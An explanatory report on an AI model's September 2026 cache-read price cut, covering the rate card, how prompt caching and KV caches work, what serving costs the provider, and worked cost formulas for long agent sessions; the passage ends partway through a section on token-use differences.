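# Claude Fable 5.1's cache-read price cut: where the savings come from and what they mean for competition

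## The September 2026 price change

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a large language model for coding, research and office work. The headline prices stayed the same as for its predecessor, Fable 5, at $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes. But Anthropic cut the price of cache reads, which reuse text that the model has already processed, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. It estimated that this would lower the cost of typical work by about 25%, and the cost of work that the model does in many steps with little supervision by up to about 45%.

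Fable is the top tier of Anthropic's range, above Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large), according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said it could work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude model. Fable 5.1 also has a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability document published with the release. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 lifts some of those blocks for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. The new cache-read price applies to both models.

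### What the customer pays for

Anthropic estimates in *Pricing*, its reference page for developers, that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. It charges by the token, with different rates for the tokens that go into the model and the tokens that come out.

The input tokens make up the context, which consists of the user's instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, any files, and the record of the session so far. Context grows quickly, since an average web page adds about 2,500 tokens and a PDF of a research paper can add 125,000. Fable 5.1 accepts up to a million tokens at once, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000.

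A turn is one request to the model and its reply. A simple question takes one turn. An agent is a model that works through a task over many turns, calling a tool, for instance to search a folder or run a test, and using the result to decide on the next step. A task can take hundreds of turns, and nearly all of the context is sent back to the model on each one. TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%* listed what agents typically resend: a code repository, system instructions, technical documentation, tool specifications and the history of earlier work. One early customer, the finance software company Ramp, ran Fable 5.1 for 38 hours on a single machine-learning task. A session like that can send the model the same material many times. Prompt caching makes the repeats cheaper by storing the model's processed form of the text for later turns.

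The last term is effort, a setting that controls how much a Claude model thinks and does before it answers. It has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Thinking counts as output, the most expensive kind of token, so the setting directly affects the bill. Fable 5.1 defaults to high in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to medium in the Claude.ai chat service and in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. It also defaults to high for developers who call the model from their own software, according to the reference site claudefa.st.

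### The price list

Anthropic's official rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), took effect on August 31, the day before the announcement. It lists five token charges for each model: input, output, two kinds of cache write, and cache read. A cache write is the charge for storing context the first time. It is 1.25 times the input price for five-minute storage and twice the input price for one-hour storage.

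| Price per million tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1, batch | Fable 5.1, US-only | Fable 5.1, batch and US-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $10.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $11.00 | $5.50 |
| Output | $50.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 | $55.00 | $27.50 |
| Cache write, five minutes | $12.50 | $12.50 | $6.25 | $13.75 | $6.875 |
| Cache write, one hour | $20.00 | $20.00 | $10.00 | $22.00 | $11.00 |
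| Cache read | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.125 | $0.275 | $0.1375 |

The batch rate is a 50% discount for customers who submit a large set of requests and can wait for the answers. The US-only rate adds 10% for keeping processing inside the United States. Both modifiers also applied to Fable 5, whose cache reads cost $0.50 at the batch rate and $1.10 at the US-only rate, so the reduction is 75% in every column.

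Sending the 125,000-token research paper to either model and storing it for five minutes costs $1.56. Each later turn that reuses the paper costs another 12.5 cents on Fable 5 and about 3 cents on Fable 5.1. A 750-word reply, or roughly 1,000 tokens, costs 5 cents on both models, which is less than half the cost of reusing the paper on Fable 5 but more than the cost of reusing it on Fable 5.1.

Customers have to switch to Fable 5.1 to get the new rate, because Anthropic kept Fable 5 on the rate card with cache reads at $1.00. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Fable 5.1 with standard cache reads at $0.25, although the card has no batch rate for the model on Amazon's Bedrock service. These are list prices, and large customers can negotiate discounts. The cut doesn't affect charges that don't depend on tokens, such as $10 per 1,000 web searches or $0.08 per hour for a session on Anthropic's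 own agent-hosting service.

Cache reads on Claude models cost a tenth of the input price until Fable 5.1, which reduced them to a fortieth. LiteLLM, a tool that companies use to route requests to different models and track spending, pointed out the change on release day. Its software looks up the cache-read rate in a price table and, if it finds none, charges cached tokens at the full input price. For Fable 5.1, that would make cache reads appear 40 times as expensive as they are. Anthropic has since kept the new ratio at the top of its range. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the next model's prices as $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads.

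### The 25% and 45% estimates

Anthropic presented the cut as a response to customers' complaints about price. In its launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company wrote that the model would cost "an estimated 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads" and limited the claim to "wherever usage is billed by token". For "highly agentic work", it expected savings that would often be much larger, "up to approximately 45%". The announcement later repeats both figures and adds "complex coding" to the second group.

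The billing condition covers developers who call the model through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) and companies on usage-based Enterprise plans, which Anthropic bills at the same rates. It excludes use within the limits of a flat-fee subscription, as the developer paddo noted in *Two Meters* (2026) two days after the release.

Anthropic explains the basis for its estimates in a bar chart caption. It compared the cost of the same workloads on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using four weeks of actual usage in August 2026 at default effort. With the Fable 5 cost set to 100, the typical workload, which covers Fable usage across Claude Enterprise, Claude Code and the API, costs 75 on Fable 5.1. The highly agentic workload, which Anthropic defined as work with a lot of context and many tool calls, "where cache reads make up most of the cost", costs 55.

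That last definition makes the 45% less informative, because workloads whose cost is dominated by cache reads are bound to save a lot when the price of cache reads falls. A company can't tell from the label "highly agentic" whether its own work belongs in the group, and would have to check the share of cache reads on its bill. It is also unclear what the 45% measures, since the text of the announcement gives it as an upper limit and the chart gives it as the result for the whole highly agentic group.

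Fable 5.1 was not on general sale in August, although some partners had early access, so Anthropic probably took the tokens customers had used on Fable 5 and repriced them at the new rate. The caption doesn't say so explicitly. If so, the estimates isolate the effect of the price, but they assume that Fable 5.1 needs the same number of tokens as Fable 5 for the same job, which is rarely true of a new model. The saving will be smaller if Fable 5.1 thinks longer or calls more tools, and larger if it uses fewer tokens. Measurements made after the release are needed to establish whether customers' bills fell by these amounts.

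The 25% figure is also an average across Anthropic's customers, so a customer who sends mostly short, unrelated requests might save almost nothing. The announcement gives no range or breakdown by product.

### A separate claim about effort

In the same announcement, Anthropic made a second, separate claim about cost: Fable 5.1, at low or medium effort, does about as well as Fable 5 or better, at a much lower cost. An accompanying chart plots each model's score against its mean cost per task, at all five effort levels, on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests agents on scientific research tasks. In the headline comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap far larger than the standard error of about four points. With a gap that large, a customer could plausibly run Fable 5.1 at a much lower effort level and still match Fable 5. The Anthropic system card reports a similar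 result for agentic coding tests, where Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task.

The 25% estimate assumes a customer who switches models, keeps the default settings and pays less for cache reads. To get the saving in the effort claim, the customer may also have to choose a lower effort setting and accept results around the old model's level. Claude Code defaults to high effort, so someone who never changes the setting is not running the model as the claim describes.

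The two savings can't be added together. A task's cost in dollars depends on both how many tokens the model uses and the price of each token, so the "roughly half" figure presumably already includes the cheaper cache reads, and taking another 25% off would count them twice.

### How the press described it

Most of the coverage on September 1 and 2 put the price near the top. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, called it "the developer headline" and reported the 25% and 45% figures without saying where they came from. iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) put the larger figure in its headline. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 Arrive* (2026) repeated VentureBeat's view that Anthropic was changing the economics of long-running agents. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*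 (2026) was worded most carefully, reporting that Anthropic had "cut costs for some users" and that the base price was unchanged. Axios also saw the release as an effort to keep customers, since it combined the lower price with new privacy options and safeguards that interrupt harmless work less often.

Some accounts did not clearly separate price from effort. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* says the new model achieves the same results at much lower costs, but omits the condition about low or medium effort. 9to5Mac reported the two claims separately and quoted Anthropic on each.

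In a smaller error, TechSpot attributed to Anthropic the statement that cached material can account for half or more of token use in some long tasks. The chart caption is about cost. The difference could mislead someone trying to predict a bill, because cached tokens were already so cheap that their share of the cost is much smaller than their share of the tokens. Suppose half the tokens in a Fable 5 session were cache reads at $1.00 per million and the other half were ordinary input at $10. The cache reads would make up only about 9% of the bill, and the new price would save less than 7%. Cache reads make up most of the cost, as they do in Anthropic's highly agentic group, only when they outnumber all other tokens by more than ten to one.

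## How prompt caching works and what a cache read costs the provider

Before a language model can write the first word of a reply, it has to process the whole prompt. Engineers call this step prefill. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), an article on Anthropic's blog, describes it as "the expensive part of handling input". Prompt caching saves the result of prefill so that a later request with the same beginning can reuse it.

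### From the first request to the second

A model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a token, the model uses the keys of all earlier tokens to determine which are relevant, then blends in their values, an operation called attention. The keys and values of all the tokens so far make up the KV cache. The model uses them again for each token it writes, so they stay in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that run the model, at least until the reply is complete.

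Suppose a customer sends the 125,000-token research paper from the price example and asks for a summary. The model runs prefill on the paper and the question, then writes the summary. With caching on, the provider stores the keys and values it has just computed. When the customer asks a second question, the new request contains the paper, the first question, the summary and the second question. The system loads the stored keys and values for the paper and the first question, and runs prefill only on the summary and the second question. The provider bills the paper and the first question as a cache read and the rest as a small cache write.

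Each request in an agent's session reads nearly everything from the cache and adds only the last reply and the latest tool result. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompt caching*, the model's reply is the same as it would have been without the cache.

### The matching rules

A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. If a customer changes one word at the top of a prompt, the keys and values of every later token change too, even where the text is identical. A cache hit therefore requires an exact match from the first token onwards. To check for a match, Anthropic's system computes a hash, a short fingerprint of all the content up to a marked point, and looks for the same hash among recent requests. Every prompt starts with the tool definitions, followed by the system instructions and then the messages. Editing a tool description therefore normally invalidates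 the whole cache, but a customer can add a message at the end without invalidating any of it.

A cache also works only with the model that created it. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 compute different numbers from the same text, so a customer who switches between them mid-session has to pay to store the context again.

Stored context lasts for five minutes by default, or an hour at the higher write price, and each use restarts the timer at no extra charge. The timer runs from the start of a request, so if a reply takes four minutes to write under the default setting, the next request has to begin within about a minute of the reply's end. The minimum prompt length for caching is 512 tokens for the Fable models and up to 4,096 for some older Claude models. Anthropic processes shorter prompts without caching them and returns no error. A cache entry only becomes available once the first reply has started,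 so ten identical requests sent at the same moment can't read one another's entries.

Different organizations never share a cache, even if they send identical prompts. This probably uses more memory, since Anthropic has to store a popular document separately for each customer. But a shared cache would be a security problem, because a customer whose reply starts unusually quickly can infer that someone else has recently sent the same text.

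### What caching saves customers: the "Don't Break the Cache" experiment

In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC measured how much caching is worth to an agent's owner. They built an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web, and ran it on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the agent 10,000 tokens of system instructions and ran 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching strategy.

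They controlled what the providers cached by inserting random identifiers into the prompt. An identifier at the very start made every request unique, which gave a baseline with no caching. They compared this baseline with three strategies: caching the full context, caching only the system instructions, and an arrangement designed to keep tool results out of the cache. The table lists the reduction in cost, then the change in time before the first token of the reply arrives.

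| Model | Full context | System instructions only | Tool results excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3%, 9.5% faster | 81.4%, 10.5% faster | 79.6%, 13.0% faster |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8%, 21.8% faster | 78.5%, 22.9% faster | 78.1%, 20.9% faster |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3%, 6.0% faster | 41.4%, 6.1% faster | 27.8%, 2.9% slower |
| GPT-4o | 47.8%, 8.8% slower | 45.9%, 30.9% faster | 46.8%, 28.1% faster |

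Every strategy saved money on every model, but some reduced speed. GPT-4o became slower with full-context caching, and Gemini became slightly slower when the agent kept tool results out of the cache. Lumer and colleagues think GPT-4o lost time storing tool results that no later request would use. That is plausible, but full-context caching did not slow Claude. The 13–31% speed gain reported in the abstract leaves out Gemini, whose best result was 6.1%.

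Much of the difference in savings comes from pricing. OpenAI charged half the input price for cached tokens on GPT-4o, so caching could save at most 50%, and the measured 46–48% is close to that limit. Cached tokens on the other three models cost 10% of the input price, so pricing doesn't explain Gemini's low savings. They may be low because Google's automatic caching doesn't guarantee a hit.

The savings grew with the length of the system instructions, reaching 89% on GPT-5.2, 88% on Claude and 54% on GPT-4o at 50,000 tokens. The GPT-4o figure is more than the discount alone could produce, so the sessions without caching must also have used more tokens. Such random variation in token use makes small differences between the strategies hard to interpret.

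The paper recommends caching only stable content such as the system instructions. This suits its set-up, where the instructions were large compared with the rest of the session, but I would not extend it to a coding agent, whose history can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. On Fable 5.1, resending a token of history costs 40 times as much if it is not cached. Martin reports that caching cut spending by about 73% on a customer service benchmark with Claude Opus 5.5, where about 93% of the prompt was cacheable. That saving is similar to the Claude result.

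All of these savings are reductions in customers' bills at list prices. What a provider saves depends on the hardware.

### How much memory a token takes

*HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of flash memory for serving language models, gives the standard formula for the size of the KV cache. Per token, it comes to:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of two covers the key and the value. Each layer splits them into several parts, called KV heads, and the head dimension is how many numbers each part contains.

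Anthropic doesn't publish these figures for Claude, but Meta does for its open model Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, the formula gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A token of English text is about four bytes, so its stored form is about 80,000 times larger. The 125,000-token research paper would need 41 gigabytes, about half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At the same rate, a full context of a million tokens, which Fable 5.1 accepts but Llama does not, would need 328 gigabytes.

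### What a cache read saves the provider

A cache read lets the provider skip the arithmetic of prefill. Processing a token takes roughly two operations for every parameter (learned number) in the model, plus attention work that grows with the number of earlier tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, the first token of the paper takes about 140 billion operations, the last about 470 billion, and the whole paper roughly 38 million billion. One H100 at half its top speed would need about 75 seconds, although in practice the provider would split the job among several chips.

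An H100 can receive data from the server's ordinary memory at about 50 gigabytes per second, so loading the stored 41-gigabyte result would take one chip less than a second. By this rough estimate, loading takes about 1% as long as processing the paper again.

Measurements on real systems also show large gains, though they are smaller because a session includes work that caching can't remove. *EfficientAgent* (2026) found that reusing stored context made a coding agent run up to 11.1 times faster. In the PwC experiment, caching 50,000 tokens of instructions cut GPT-4o's time to first token from 4.3 seconds to 1.7.

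### What the provider still pays for

GPU memory is the fastest place to keep stored context between turns, but also the scarcest, because the model and all the active requests need it too. Providers can move idle context to the server's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives (SSDs). *Unified KV Pooling to Accelerate Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes how the data moves from the GPU to ordinary memory and then to the drive, and returns the same way when a request needs it. Loading from a drive is slower, so the customer waits longer.

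*Gandalf* (2026), which proposes ways to make flash drives used for caching last longer, reports a workload whose active context peaked at 8.6 terabytes. The paper argues that buying enough ordinary memory would be prohibitively expensive and that drives are a better use of the same budget.

In contrast, *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) concludes from two records of production traffic that drives are generally unnecessary, except for workloads that need extreme capacity or return to old context after a long gap. Most stored context in those records was useful only briefly, within a single session, so few requests still needed it by the time a system had moved it to a drive. The disagreement may reflect different workloads, since an agent that calls a tool every few seconds needs its context back at once, while a person might not return to a chat for an hour.

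Anthropic appears not to store cached data on drives. According to its guide, the company holds KV data "in memory only" and doesn't store it at rest. If so, cheaper flash storage can't explain the price cut, and Anthropic pays for every minute of storage in one of the more expensive kinds of memory, so a five-minute cache lifetime makes sense.

Attention also adds to the provider's costs while the model writes. For each new token, the model rereads the keys and values of the entire context, whether they came from the cache or from a fresh prefill. With the research paper loaded, Llama 3.1 70B would read 41 gigabytes of GPU memory for each token of its reply. At the H100's maximum memory speed, this takes about 12 milliseconds per token. A 1,000-token reply would therefore take about 12 seconds of chip time, far longer than it takes to load the paper from ordinary memory.

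Which charge should cover this cost is debatable. The cost arises during output, but Fable 5.1's output price doesn't rise with the length of the context. In a long Fable 5.1 session, the cache-read charge is the main one that grows with the context on each turn. Anthropic does charge more for long prompts on its small model, Haiku 5.5, where every token price is five times higher above 100,000 tokens. On Llama, a read costs about 1% of prefill if one counts only loading, and about 4% if one adds the attention work for a 200-token reply. These ratios can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's 2.5%, because that is a ratio of prices and Claude's design may be much more economical than Llama's.

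### What could make reads cheaper to serve

Storing fewer bytes per token lowers all the remaining costs. Using one byte per number instead of two halves the cache, possibly with some loss of accuracy. Attention heads can also share keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 attention heads but only 8 KV heads, which makes its cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Alibaba's coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with 48 layers and 4 KV heads, needs about 98,000 bytes per token, less than a third of what Llama needs. Other methods delete the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant, at the risk that they will be needed later.

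Providers can also choose better which tokens to keep in the cache. Every token takes up the same space, but later tokens take more arithmetic to compute than earlier ones. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes a system called Penelope that uses this difference. When memory runs short, Penelope keeps the opening that many sessions share, such as the system instructions, and starts deleting just after it, because those tokens take the least arithmetic to recompute of the ones remaining. It can later recompute the deleted tokens and still use the rest of the cache. In the Llama example, deleting the first half of the research paper would free half the memory, and restoring it would take only about 36% of the original arithmetic.

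More memory doesn't always help. According to *EfficientAgent*, moving context to ordinary memory helps if the chip has little computing power relative to the speed of its connection to that memory and the memory can also hold all the context that agents will soon return to. If the memory is too small, the system may discard each session's context shortly before the agent needs it, which wastes the work of storing it.

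Better use of flash has produced modest gains so far. *Bridging LLM Serving and CXL-SSDs with Chunk-Aware KV Cache Management* (2026) tested flash drives that a processor can address like ordinary memory. The workload simulated 48 coding sessions of 6 to 18 turns, grouped so that each group shared the context of one code repository. The paper's software cut the 90th-percentile wait for the first token, which only the slowest tenth of requests exceed, by 17% compared with the unmodified drive. The typical request was no faster, because many sessions shared much of the stored context.

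### Possible reasons for the 2.5% rate

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what it spends to serve a cache read, so the reasons for the cut can only be inferred. Fable 5.1 may be cheaper to serve than Fable 5, for instance because it stores fewer bytes per token. That would explain why Anthropic left Fable 5's cache-read price unchanged, but it could also have done so to move customers to its new model.

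Alternatively, the old price may have been far above cost, and Anthropic may have accepted a lower margin. The earlier rate was 10% of the input price for large and small models alike, but the true cost probably wasn't the same share for each. Llama 3.1 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but stores only 2.5 times as many bytes per token. A cache read should therefore be cheaper, relative to prefill, on a larger model. Anthropic's prices now follow that order, at 2.5% of the input price for Fable 5.2, 5% for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 10% for Haiku 5.5. The company could have arrived at these rates by bringing its prices closer to costs that hadn't changed.

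Two other pieces of evidence favor the margin explanation, though neither is conclusive. In *Anthropic推出Fable 5.1*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Yang (杨) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, described the cut as a response to customer feedback. The article mentions no saving in serving costs. Anthropic also halved the cache-read price of Sonnet 5.5, from $0.20 to $0.10, between early October and early December without releasing a new version of the model. A new model design can't explain that cut, although better serving software could.

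The third possibility is that Anthropic expected to recover the revenue through other charges. Customers could spend more on other tokens if the new model writes more for each task or if cheaper reads lead them to run longer sessions. Output costs 200 times as much per token as a cache read on Fable 5.1, so a small increase in output can offset a large saving on reads. Anthropic kept its other token prices the same when it cut the cache-read price, and it lowered input and output prices by 20% with Fable 5.2.

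Anthropic's charges for storage look out of proportion to one another. On Fable 5.1, keeping context for an hour instead of five minutes adds $7.50 per million tokens to the write price, but a later read restarts the full hour for $0.25 per million. If an hour of storage cost Anthropic close to $7.50, it would lose money on customers who return once an hour. More likely, the write price includes a large margin, or covers context that customers store and never use again. For comparison, Google charged a separate $4.50 per million tokens per hour for cache storage in January 2026.

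Outsiders could test the first explanation by sending Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 the same cached prompts, from 10,000 tokens up to nearly a million, and comparing how much each model slows down as the context grows. A model that stores fewer bytes per token has less to read for each token it writes, so it should slow down less. Differences in hardware and server load would blur the result, but a fourfold reduction in stored data should be visible. Testing the margin explanation would require Anthropic's accounts. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing by September, according to Yang, and a public prospectus might show whether its gross margin fell after the cut. Comparing the number of output tokens that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 use for the same tasks would reveal a shift to other charges.

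## How a cheaper cache read lowers the bill of a long session

Anthropic's API returns four token counts with every reply: uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output. The token bill for a session multiplies each count by its price and adds up the results over all the turns:

bill = uncached input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price

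*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this sum to analyze what Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost on 500 real software problems. Anyone can do the same from their own logs, but the name input_tokens is misleading, because that field counts only the tokens after the last cached block. If someone asks a 50-token question about a cached document of 200,000 tokens, the document is counted under cache_read_input_tokens instead, as Anthropic's caching guide explains.

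### The saving at fixed token counts

Fable 5.1 changes only one of the four prices. If both models use the same tokens, the bill falls by 75% of whatever part of it went to cache reads. Let r be the cache-read share, the fraction of the bill that goes to cache reads at Fable 5's prices. Then:

saving = 0.75 × r

For example, a session that costs $10 on Fable 5, with $4 of that going to cache reads, costs $7 on Fable 5.1. Here r is 40% and the saving is 30%.

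The formula can also be used to work out how much of the old bill went to cache reads. Anthropic's estimated saving of 25% for typical workloads implies a third, and its estimate of 45% for highly agentic work implies 60%. The second result fits Anthropic's definition of highly agentic work, in which cache reads are most of the cost. Every real session saves less than the 75% maximum, because the customer also pays to store text in the cache and for the model's output.

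A customer who has only Fable 5.1 bills can multiply the cache-read charge by four to restore the old price, since the price cut has already reduced the share of the bill that goes to reads. If reads are 11% of a Fable 5.1 bill, they would have been about a third of the bill for the same tokens at Fable 5's prices.

Anthropic later lowered every token price by a fifth with Fable 5.2, so a customer whose token use stays the same pays 20% less than on Fable 5.1, whatever the value of r.

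### Why the share grows with the session

Each turn adds only the last reply and the latest tool result to the cache, but rereads everything before them. The number of tokens read from the cache therefore grows with the session, while cache writes and output depend on what is new in that turn.

Suppose a session starts with C tokens of context and adds d tokens on each later turn. Over T turns, the total is:

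cache reads = (T − 1) × C + d × (T − 1) × (T − 2) / 2

The first term counts the starting context, which the model rereads on every turn but the first. The second counts the tokens added later. The model rereads those added on turn 2 on each of the T − 2 turns that follow, those added on turn 3 on T − 3 turns, and so on down to zero. This second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so in a long session, doubling the turns nearly quadruples the total cache reads. Cache writes total C + d × (T − 1) tokens, and output is a fixed amount per turn, so both grow only linearly with the number of turns.

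Bai and colleagues attribute the high cost of agents to growth in input tokens. They call this growth "exponential", but it is quadratic, which is still enough to make cache reads the largest item. In their Sonnet 4.5 runs, cache reads cost more than any other kind of token in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks. In one run that they traced turn by turn, the cost of reads rose steadily, and the expensive turns were those in which the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote a script. A lower read price reduces the steadily rising cost of reads but not the extra cost of those turns.

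Storing a tool result in the cache costs $12.50 per million tokens, and each later turn adds another $1.00 on Fable 5 or $0.25 on Fable 5.1. Rereading the result costs more than storing it did after about 13 turns on Fable 5, but only after more than 50 on Fable 5.1. The model's own replies cost more because the customer pays $50 per million tokens when the model writes them, the write price when they join the context on the next turn, and the read price on each turn after that. Fable models also keep their earlier thinking in the context by default, so customers pay all three charges for thinking tokens too.

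*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), which estimates caching costs for a large group of agents, arrives at a similar split. With cache reads at 10% of the input price, it puts the input cost of an agent's session in proportion to 0.05T² + 3.05T. At Fable 5.1's 2.5%, the same derivation gives 0.0125T² + 3.0125T. The price cut divides the squared term by four and barely touches the other. In this formula, the squared term overtakes the linear one at 61 turns under the old ratio and at 241 under the new one. (The linear term is too large for Anthropic's prices, since it charges new tokens three times the input price in total, so the real crossovers would come earlier.)

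### Evidence from real sessions

The formula assumes that every turn adds the same amount to the context. Real sessions are less regular, but the general pattern holds up well. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, on earlier Claude models. It divides each of the 23 sessions that had at least 20 turns into ten equal parts. On average, the model read 70,000 cached tokens per turn in the first part and 372,000 in the last, a 5.3-fold increase, while output per turn stayed about the same. Context grew in all 23 sessions.

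Within a single task, however, reads per turn grew only 1.4-fold. Most of the context came from earlier tasks in the same session. A small request can therefore have a high cache-read share late in a long session, even if it would have a low one in a new session.

Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, compared the costs of 600 published coding-agent runs on two open-weight models, assuming a nearly perfect cache. Cost rose with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. It would have cost four times as much if cost grew with the square of the number of turns. The increase was smaller partly because writes and output grow only linearly and partly because the longer runs had smaller tool results. Kumar and Pandey point out that some link between turns and cost is inevitable, since the cost is a sum over turns. But an exponent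 above one means that later turns tend to cost more, which is the effect of rereading.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and files, and generates a 500-token reply on each turn. On every turn after the first, it caches 1,500 new tokens, made up of its previous reply and a 1,000-token tool result. It uses five-minute cache writes and never misses the cache.

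Over 50 turns, the agent reads 49 × 20,000 = 980,000 tokens of starting context and 1,500 × 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,764,000 tokens of additions from the cache. These roughly 2.74 million tokens cost $2.74 on Fable 5 and $0.69 on Fable 5.1. The agent also stores 93,500 tokens in the cache for $1.17 and writes 25,000 tokens of output for $1.25, at the same prices on both models. The total bill falls 40%, from $5.16 to $3.10.

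| Turns | Cache reads (tokens) | Reads at old price | Writes | Output | Fable 5 bill | Fable 5.1 bill | Cache-read share (r) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 million | $0.23 | $0.42 | $0.25 | $0.90 | $0.73 | 26% | 19% |
| 50 | 2.74 million | $2.74 | $1.17 | $1.25 | $5.16 | $3.10 | 53% | 40% |
| 100 | 9.26 million | $9.26 | $2.11 | $2.50 | $13.86 | $6.92 | 67% | 50% |
| 200 | 33.53 million | $33.53 | $3.98 | $5.00 | $42.51 | $17.36 | 79% | 59% |

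At 50 turns, cache reads are 96% of tokens but only 53% of the bill. The saving reaches Anthropic's 25% figure for typical use at turn 17 and its 45% figure for agentic use at turn 71. Neither length is extreme for an agent. Across Kumar and Pandey's four combinations of model and agent software, the median run took between 60 and 134 turns. In this example, sessions of 60 and 134 turns would save 43% and 54%.

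The cut also makes long sessions cheaper relative to short ones. Going from 100 turns to 200 multiplies the Fable 5 bill by 3.1 and the Fable 5.1 bill by 2.5.

The table's example is a fairly light session, with about 93,000 cached tokens per turn in the 100-turn row. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* works through a 100-turn run with an average context of roughly 330,000 tokens. On Claude Opus 5, where cache reads cost $0.50 per million tokens, Alderson puts the charge for those reads alone at $16.31. The same reads would cost about $32.60 on Fable 5 and $8.15 on Fable 5.1.

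Context size alone is a poor guide to r, because r also depends on how many turns it took to reach that size. In the example, cache reads reach half the total cost at turn 43, when the context holds 83,000 tokens. In a real conversation that cost $12.93, described in exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, they reached half at 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end, probably because the agent added fewer tokens per turn. If the agent in the example added 750 tokens per turn instead of 1,500, it would need 99 turns instead of 50 to reach 93,500 tokens, and it would read twice as much from the cache. A Fable 5 session with an 87% cache-read share would cost 65% less on Fable 5.1.

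### Where the growth stops

The quadratic growth stops when the context window fills up and the software has to shorten the history, a step called compaction. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents*, Chen and Shi (2026) estimate that a Claude Code session reading large files would fill a 200,000-token window in 12 to 15 turns. They extrapolated that figure from a five-turn session, and they work at Paritok, which makes software for compressing agents' context.

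Fable 5.1's window is five times as large, so the agent in the worked example would fill it after about 650 turns, having saved 69% by then. With compaction, r levels off much sooner. If the agent cut its context back to 20,000 tokens every 100 turns, each stretch of 100 turns would cost about as much as the first, and the saving would stay near 50% however long the session lasted.

### Changing the assumptions

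The next table keeps the session at 50 turns and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which shows a single 1,000-token question with a 500-token reply.

| Session | Fable 5 bill | Fable 5.1 bill | Cache-read share (r) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $5.16 | $3.10 | 53% | 40% |
| 100,000 tokens of starting context | $10.08 | $5.08 | 66% | 50% |
| One-hour cache writes | $5.86 | $3.81 | 47% | 35% |
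| One missed cache, on turn 26 | $5.81 | $3.79 | 46% | 35% |
| 2,000 output tokens per turn | $11.60 | $8.21 | 39% | 29% |
| One short question, nothing to reuse | $0.035 | $0.035 | 0% | 0% |

A larger starting context raises the saving because the customer stores it once and the agent rereads it 49 times. More output lowers the saving, even though longer replies also add to later reads. At these prices, output makes up most of the bill for an agent that writes a lot on every turn, and the price of output hasn't changed.

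One-hour writes add $0.70 to the bill on both models. A pause of more than five minutes halfway through the session costs about as much, since the agent has to store 56,000 tokens again instead of reading them. These extra charges make up a larger share of the bill on Fable 5.1, where reads are cheaper.

Caching still pays for itself after the same number of reads as before the cut. According to Anthropic, five-minute storage becomes cheaper than sending the same text uncached each time after one read, and one-hour storage after two. On Fable 5.1, storing text for an hour and reading it once costs 2.025 times the input price, slightly more than the 2.0 times for sending it uncached twice, so one-hour storage still needs a second read to save money.

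### When the new model uses different amounts of tokens

Like Anthropic's estimates, all these savings assume that Fable 5.1 uses the same tokens as Fable 5. The token-use ratio, q, allows for a difference. It is the cost of the new model's tokens divided by the cost of the old model's tokens, both at the old prices. The full comparison is then:

new bill ÷ old bill = q × (1 − 0.75 × r)

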